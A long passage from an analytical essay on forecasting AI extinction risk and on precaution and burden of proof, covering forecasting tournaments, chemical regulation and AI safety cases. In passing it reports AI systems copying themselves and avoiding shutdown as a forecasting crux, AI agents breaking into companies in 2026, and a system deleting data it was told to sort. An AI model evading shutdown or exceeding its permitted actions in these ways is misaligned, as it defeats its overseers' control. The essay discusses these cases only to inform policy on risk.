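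The method did well in an experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. Some could win $100 for being close to the truth, some for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and some only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which also scored how well people judged their own uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching the truth.

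In that experiment, however, a little research brought people closer to the right answer. Reciprocal scoring depends on research having this effect, because it can't penalise a mistake that everyone shares. If both groups believe a risk is 5% when it is really 0.05%, someone who says 5% wins the prize over someone who has worked out the true figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction from AI. They also suggest that people in later tournaments may start from the published medians and adjust them only slightly. Something similar could have happened in the first tournament, since its briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

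### Three per cent and 0.38 per cent

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Members of both groups disagreed widely among themselves.

| Group | A quarter answered below | Median | A quarter answered above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

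The individual answers varied far more than the table shows. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* lists them as yearly risks, which a reader can convert into a total for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100:

total risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)⁷⁸

The median over all participants, 0.0129% a year, comes to about 1%. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to about 37%, and the highest was about 92%.

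Months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it more likely that people looked for support for what they already believed, especially on long-range questions, where they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long range.

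The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would reasonably give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because the worried participants were wrong about something the organisers could check.

There are also more ordinary explanations for why the two groups did not persuade each other. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the two groups had already been working for months when they met. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. Many other superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with much expertise in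 machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. So while the tournament is good evidence that these people did not persuade one another, it is weaker evidence that nobody could have persuaded them.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and wondered whether he should defer to so many qualified people. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He noted that the experts and superforecasters had not deferred to each other either.

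### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, on AI alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute recruited 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI was very unlikely and 11 who were seriously concerned about one. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were specialists whom the project's funder and other effective altruists had recommended. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31.

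The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not why they had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

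The institute asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. A crux is thus a precursor named in advance. One of the strongest was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group said they would worry less if AI progressed for years without such a demonstration.

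The institute calculated that answering even this question would narrow the gap between opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points on average, while the median pair stood 22.7 points apart. One reason is that people who knew of an observation likely to settle their argument would already disagree less. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did demonstrate dangerous behaviour, but breaking into a company differs from copying oneself and escaping shutdown, so they don't obviously answer the question.

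The groups were closer on some questions than on their headline forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

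The two groups based these dates on different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans came. Both observations are true, but neither shows which reference class fits AI.

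The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the group's position required such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That is a fair reason to start from a low probability, but the sceptics' forecast for 2450 was also far beyond anything they could check.

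### What had happened by 2025

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, so the organisers could compare the groups' accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the four relevant questions were about AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

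| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. They gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that result alone favours the experts' picture of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. The likelihood ratios for the four results should not simply be multiplied together, because all four results probably have the same cause, which is that AI improved faster than expected.

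But a mistake about the speed of AI progress does not explain most of the disagreement over extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose only from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the experts' figure. They mostly doubted that such an AI would kill everyone, and AI test scores are not direct evidence about that.

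Across all the questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. In climate technology, both groups expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

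Overall, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat the rule that assumed trends would continue.

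This result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and always predicting no change will beat most people until something changes. Someone following that rule in 1984 would have wrongly predicted that Antarctica's ozone would stay at its usual level for the season.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of any long-range risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. With only 38 questions, many on related subjects, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one.

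The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes an institute report in which the median superforecaster expected AI to match the best human forecasters' results by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts did, so some of them seem to have learned from the results.

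Even so, the institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. People who know they were too cautious last time may still not adjust enough.

### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

The tournament's next large set of questions can be scored in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over longer periods. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy searched for past attempts to forecast at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Most forecasters had been too vague for anyone to tell whether they were right, few had given probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their results with.

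In 2023, Tetlock and several colleagues published one of the few careful studies of long-range forecasting. It used forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better than the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster for borders than for nuclear weapons as the forecasts extended further ahead.

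This suggests that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible, at least for things that change slowly and have a history to learn from. When the first of these specialists made their forecasts, they had more than forty years of countries acquiring nuclear weapons, or deciding not to, to study, while people forecasting extinction from AI have no comparable record.

### Should governments use these numbers?

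Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, and they use it to argue that governments should ignore such estimates of extinction risk. Forecasters have no reference class for extinction by AI and no theory for calculating its probability. The tournament's written explanations, they say, contain speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. The formula for argument failure also requires forecasters to know the chance that their own model is wrong, which nobody can calculate.

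They also argue that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom without giving them reasons they can examine. A 3% estimate from a forecaster with a good record is not such a reason if it comes without an explanation. A government should therefore not ban the release of AI models because of such an estimate, even though a person may use one to place a bet.

Then there is their claim that nobody could catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers, which rests on their comparison of a perfect forecaster with an equally well-informed one who never goes below 1%. If events of every probability are equally common, the two rules differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. On average this costs the cautious forecaster something like 0.01², or 0.0001, per forecast under the logarithmic scoring rule. Luck makes the average score over N forecasts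 vary by about

√(0.1 / N)

With a million forecasts, luck shifts the average scores by about 0.0003, enough to hide the difference between the forecasters. A hundred million forecasts reduce that to about 0.00003, so the better forecaster stands out. Under the Brier score the difference is closer to 0.01³, or 0.000001, so it takes about a trillion forecasts to detect.

The figure is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different sets of events, so one may get luckier events than the other. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck affects both equally, and a similar calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand forecasts under either rule. Only about a thousand of those would be about events with a true chance below 1%.

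Asking only about unlikely events would be an even better test for exaggeration. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Such a test can therefore detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events, but testing whether someone can tell one in a million from one in ten thousand would take tens of thousands of questions.

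Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument about dissimilar events. A forecaster could pass that test on earthquakes, coups and lottery wins and still exaggerate the danger from AI, because skill at forecasting those events may not carry over to AI. They add that people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it. They also note that the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher probability.

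These pressures may be real, but the tournament also shows errors in the other direction. Six superforecasters gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor set underestimation aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others. That argument doesn't show whether the figures are too high or too low.

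One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. It is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

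A related objection is that a government cannot avoid a number by declining to state one. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The programme pays for itself if

0.5 × p × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which is true when p, the chance of the disaster, is above 0.02%. A government that looks only at expected costs and turns the programme down is acting as if the chance were lower than that, whether or not any official has said so. Writing the number down at least lets other people dispute it.

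Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the calculation is misleading because the loss is so large. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, any probability above zero justifies almost any measure, and the result depends on a figure that nobody can defend. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. A government may also refuse the programme because it doubts the programme would work, or because the programme would violate people's rights, and such a refusal implies nothing about p. The objection is strongest for cheap measures that almost certainly help, and weakest for drastic ones whose effects are as uncertain as the danger.

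A government can't decide what to do from a probability of extinction alone, even a reliable one. Another commenter on the essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for the Earth. If everyone is certain that engineers will deflect it, the chance of disaster is close to zero, but the engineers are still needed. A superforecaster who gives a probability of 0.38% may likewise be expecting governments to act in time, and a minister who did nothing because the figure was low would remove part of the basis for it.

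It would be more useful for policy to ask forecasters how much a particular measure would change the risk than to ask them for a probability of extinction. Karger and colleagues asked this kind of question during the pandemic. They had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate American deaths from Covid with no new policy, and then with each of 11 policies and two combinations of them, assuming the government acted immediately. Those forecasters had months of data on a disease that was already spreading. For AI, they would have to estimate a measure's effect on systems that do not yet exist, so their answers would be no easier to check than a probability of extinction.

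## Who must prove what: precaution and two chemical laws

The forecasters in the tournament could leave their disagreement unresolved, but a government has to choose a policy in the meantime, even if that policy is to change nothing. Laws often make this choice by giving one side the burden of proof. That phrase has two meanings, and people who argue about new technologies often confuse them.

In an argument, only people who make a claim have to give reasons for it. "This chemical is safe" is a claim, just as "this chemical causes cancer" is. In a decision, the burden of proof determines what people do while neither side has proved its case. A juror who thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof. The acquittal doesn't show that the 70% estimate was wrong.

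A chemical may stay on sale because nobody has proved it harmful, but that isn't evidence that it is harmless. CFC producers wanted proof of ozone loss before governments interfered. Their demand was no reason to think the gases were safe. The physicists who reviewed the colliders accepted the burden of proof in the debate and gave reasons to think the colliders were safe, although their critics had not proved any danger.

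### Proving harm under the American law

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, put most of the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 62,000 chemicals were already on sale, and companies could keep selling them without testing them. The EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts of it were reaching people or the environment. The agency therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could require a test. By 2005, according to Congress's Government Accountability Office, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of those 62,000 chemicals and had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals, including CFCs in spray cans.

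Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, should have been an easy case, because its dust was known to cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. The EPA began work on it in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, and to cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

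Asbestos companies and others sued, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (5th Cir. 1991). Under TSCA, the EPA had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately, and the ruling depended largely on that phrase. The judges found that the EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation and no asbestos. They said it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, worked out the costs and benefits, and moved to stricter options only if the milder ones were not enough.

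Suppose, using invented numbers, that workplace controls would save 130 lives for $150 million and a ban would save 148 lives for $800 million. The ban would cost about $5.4 million per life saved on average, but compared with the controls, it would save 18 more lives for an extra $650 million, or about $36 million each. An agency that compares the ban only with doing nothing will miss the second figure.

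The EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The agency answered that the ban would also save lives after 2000, which it had not counted. The judges would not let uncounted lives justify such a cost, and objected that the EPA had chosen to stop counting after only thirteen years. They pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation ended.

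This was partly the EPA's fault, since it could have calculated further ahead. But a rule that requires the regulator to calculate the benefits of every milder option is hardest to satisfy when the harm takes decades to appear.

The judges also criticised the EPA for refusing to estimate the harm from substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer. They noted that the agency had tried to shift the burden of proof by requiring anyone who wanted an exemption for an irreplaceable product to convince the EPA that they deserved it.

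### What happened to asbestos

The EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists what remained illegal after the ruling: flooring felt, rollboard, some kinds of paper, and any new use of asbestos. According to Rothschild (2024), people long thought TSCA had little practical force after this defeat, and most chemicals on the American market have never been tested for safety.

Asbestos mostly disappeared from new products anyway. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, according to the US Geological Survey, as safety agencies tightened the limits on dust and workers sued manufacturers. The lawsuits worked partly because mesothelioma is rare in people who have never breathed asbestos, so victims could trace their illness to a product. Lawsuits are much less useful against a chemical that slightly raises the rate of a common disease.

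When Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016, it removed the words "least burdensome" and told the EPA to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. The agency must still consider cost when it chooses a restriction. The EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk, and it has deadlines for reviewing old chemicals. A company can't start making a new chemical until the agency has assessed the chemical's risk.

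In March 2024 the EPA used these powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, and gave some chlorine factories up to twelve years to stop using it. Industry groups challenged the ban in the same appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited the 1991 ruling in a brief. In June 2025 the EPA told the court it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan the next month.

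### Supplying data under the European law

The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, has the opposite default, which officials summarise as "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply information on its hazards. Larger quantities require more tests. Chemicals already on sale had to meet the same rules, with the last deadline in 2018.

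Under REACH, officials who want to restrict a chemical must still show that its risk is unacceptable. Companies do not have to prove that every chemical is safe. But companies bear more of the burden of proof for a few dozen especially hazardous chemicals, which they may use only with permission. To get it, a company must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

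| | TSCA before 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals already on sale | Stayed on sale unless the EPA justified a restriction | Companies had to register them by 2018 |
| Data | Tests ordered on fewer than 200 chemicals by 2005 | Dossiers on about 21,500 chemicals by mid-2018 |
| Restrictions | Five chemicals or groups by 2005 | About 70 entries, many carried over from older laws |
| Main weakness | Companies had little reason to look for hazards | Many dossiers are incomplete |

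The figures are not strictly comparable, because American companies also supplied some data voluntarily and a registered chemical is not always well studied. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the dossiers on the most heavily produced chemicals did not meet the requirements. Europe's asbestos ban came from an earlier directive, not REACH, and nearly all uses had ended by 2005.

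Before REACH passed, the European Commission estimated that the law would cost €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion and bring health benefits worth about €50 billion over thirty years. The Commission calculated the benefits by assuming that chemicals cause 1% of all disease and that REACH would prevent a tenth of that. If REACH prevents only a hundredth of the disease caused by chemicals, the benefit is €5 billion, about the same as the higher cost estimate. The true benefit is very hard to measure because many of these diseases take decades to appear and have several causes. REACH has clearly produced more information than TSCA did, but it is still uncertain how much it has improved people's health.

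### The precautionary principle

REACH cites the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against a serious harm before anyone is certain of it. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or which measures a government should take.

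In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They said that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. They did not limit the precautions to cases of serious harm or to cost-effective measures.

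The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing also has risks. Strict drug testing protects patients from unsafe drugs, but others can die waiting for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The judges in the asbestos case had made a similar point about the risks of substitutes. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, and are often more afraid of new risks than familiar ones.

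This is a good objection to any rule that treats all possible harms alike. The Wingspread group could answer that it also asked people to examine the alternatives, including taking no action. But comparing alternatives requires a way to weigh one risk against another, and the group's statement doesn't provide one.

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors proposed a narrower rule in 2014. They would apply the principle only to harm that is irreversible and could spread through a whole system, such as the collapse of the world's ecosystems, and use ordinary risk management for everything else. Their reason is that small risks of ruin add up. If an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 times is

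1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A gambler who loses everything cannot win it back, however good the average odds are.

The calculation assumes that each use carries an independent chance of ruin. Suppose instead there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a technology will cause ruin on first use and a 999 in 1,000 chance that it is harmless. The total risk is then 1 in 1,000 however often people use it. Many disputes about new technologies are partly of this second kind, because people do not know whether the mechanism for harm is real.

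People can also disagree about which risks count as system-wide under the narrower rule. Taleb and his co-authors include genetically modified crops but not nuclear power stations. Many plant scientists would disagree about the crops, and in 2016 America's National Academies found no substantiated evidence that eating them was riskier than eating conventional ones. CFCs clearly posed a system-wide risk, and mirror bacteria would too if the warning about them is right. But a committee applying the rule in 1974 could also have included recombinant DNA, and that might have delayed the experiments that later reassured biologists.

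### The break-even probability

A more exact way to compare a precaution with doing nothing is to work out its break-even probability, the chance of harm at which the precaution costs as much as the loss it is expected to prevent:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution / (share of the risk it removes × size of the loss)

Suppose a precaution costs $10 and halves the chance of losing $1,000. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss without it is higher than the break-even probability, which is 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%.

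| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 1% |
| 10 | Half | 2% |
| 10 | A tenth | 10% |
| 1 | Half | 0.2% |
| 10, plus a 1% chance of causing an equal loss | Half | 4% |

The last row deals with Sunstein's objection by counting the precaution's own risk as part of its cost.

Working out the break-even probability can show whether a disagreement about risk matters. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If the break-even probability is 2%, only the expert should support the precaution, but if it is 0.2%, both should, even if they still disagree about the risk. They must still agree on the cost, the loss and how well the precaution would work, and the last of these may be as hard to estimate as the danger.

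### The value of waiting

The formula compares acting with not acting, but people can often postpone the choice. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive later, it can be worth giving up some benefit to keep the choice open.

Suppose a new product would bring a gain of 50 if it is safe and a loss of 300 if it is harmful, and there is a 10% chance that it is harmful. Once released, it cannot be recalled. Releasing it now has an expected value of

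0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 300 = 15

That is positive, so someone who considered only this option would go ahead. But suppose a year's research would reveal whether the product is harmful, and the delay would reduce the gain to 40. The company would release it only if it was safe, for an expected value of

0.9 × 40 = 36

so waiting is worth 21 more. If the research revealed nothing and the company then released the product anyway, the expected value would fall to 6, and the delay would have been a waste. If the company could withdraw a harmful product after losing only 30, releasing it now would be worth 42, and waiting would again be a mistake.

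Waiting is most useful when people cannot undo the decision and are likely to learn something in the meantime. The pause in recombinant DNA research led to experiments that tested the danger, but a moratorium with no plan for research may only postpone the same argument.

It also matters whether people are waiting to restrict a technology or to approve it. The effects of waiting to restrict CFCs, for example, were hard to undo. Refusing a technology can be irreversible too, since a patient who dies before a drug is approved can't benefit from it.

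### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The break-even probability shrinks as the possible loss grows. If a precaution costs 10 and halves the risk, the break-even probability is 2% for a loss of 1,000 but one in 50 billion for a loss of a trillion. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is one in 50 billion or one in 50 trillion, yet the decision would depend on the difference.

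Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a version by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a much larger reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more, on average, than the wallet. Someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected value has to hand over the wallet.

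People have suggested several solutions, each with a drawback. One is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. But 10,000 separate risks of one in two million add up to about 0.5%, and this rule would ignore them all. Another is to limit how much any loss can count, but then, past some point, a worse disaster counts for almost no more than a smaller one. A third is to look for an equally likely possibility with the opposite effect, as Ord and colleagues did with the dropped pencil. This works only if the two possibilities balance.

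Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager is fair when an advocate relies on the size of the loss and says little about its probability. It doesn't apply to someone who has reasons for a probability like 3%, and people routinely insure against far less likely losses. A critic who thinks that estimate is much too high should dispute it.

### Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people should go ahead with AI even though nobody can foresee its effects. Scott Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, quotes him at length. Cowen pointed out that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and that using fire was a good decision overall despite its dangers. He also thought that long arguments about AI make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe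 how everything could be destroyed than how a complex society would adapt.

Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that we have no idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict the result, but few people would conclude that it was safe. Alexander then considered three ways to rescue the argument.

The first argument is that no major invention has ever killed everyone, so AI probably won't. Alexander replied that a pessimist could instead count about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out its predecessor. That count is his loose summary of human evolution, but the optimist's comparison is just as debatable. The second argument is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%. But the outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone can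 lengthen the list by inventing more. The third is that people should assign zero probability to whatever nobody has proved. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Uncertainty doesn't imply danger either. Alexander writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance, because no two of them can be true together. The probability depends on how people divide up the possibilities, which was also the problem with the list of a hundred outcomes. Alexander didn't use this rule to reach his own estimate of 33%, but the only support he gives for that number in this essay is that he has thought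 about the question a lot.

Both men therefore still need to give reasons. Cowen's point about pessimism justifies some suspicion of disaster stories, but it doesn't show what is wrong with any particular one. His historical examples also come from inventions that people still use and mostly value. And "take the plunge" is advice about a decision, so he would have to show that wrongly going ahead would be less bad than wrongly waiting.

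### A legal argument for acting first

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, makes a legal case for regulating AI before anyone can calculate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to limiting freedom because of contested beliefs, and Tokson replied that their objection would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities.

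Tokson recommends "maximin", or choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is attractive because it doesn't require a probability, but taken literally it would mean giving up any benefit to avoid a one-in-a-trillion disaster. Tokson avoids this by applying the rule only to "nontrivial" risks of catastrophe, so he still needs a rough probability. The rule also gives no clear answer if regulation could also lead to catastrophe, for instance if careful developers fall behind reckless ones.

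To support his claim that the risk is substantial, he cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. In a large survey of this kind that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran in 2023, the share who answered 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. It was a majority for only some wordings, though even 38% is a large share.

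Tokson also thinks people can estimate the danger by multiplying the chances of each step it requires. Someone has to build AI that surpasses humans, it has to have goals that conflict with ours, and the conflict has to end in extinction. He finds precedents for each step, including chess programs, a system that was told to sort data quickly and deleted it instead, and the animals that people have driven extinct. These precedents show that each step is possible, but not how likely it is, so the estimates can vary as widely as they did for mirror bacteria.

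He concedes that regulation could still be unjustified if its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. He regarded California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI, as a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it later that month.

### Safety cases

In some industries, a company must argue that an operation is safe before starting it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An outside regulator must accept the operator's safety case before the platform can operate.

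Requiring a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone looks hard for danger. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the hazard, partly because its writers assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe.

AI companies began to take up the idea more seriously after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that "structured safety documentation" should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous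 as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model.

Under these guidelines, the people running the training have to convince their own company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the case, and that each should be able to veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release.

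This gives researchers who see a problem more power to stop a run, but the reviewers still work for a company that gains from continuing. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, had already complained that AI companies choose their own limits on risk and use terms such as "safety case" in a weaker sense than engineers do. They contrast this with nuclear power, where elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much risk was acceptable. The risk analyst Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year. Nobody yet knows how to calculate a comparable figure for an AI system, so a limit would not be enough without a way to check whether a system met it.

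In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make a sufficient case for a very advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, as Weinberg had worried about lists of reactor failures. He also wanted any attempt by a model to break its limits to count as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it.

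### Who has to convince whom

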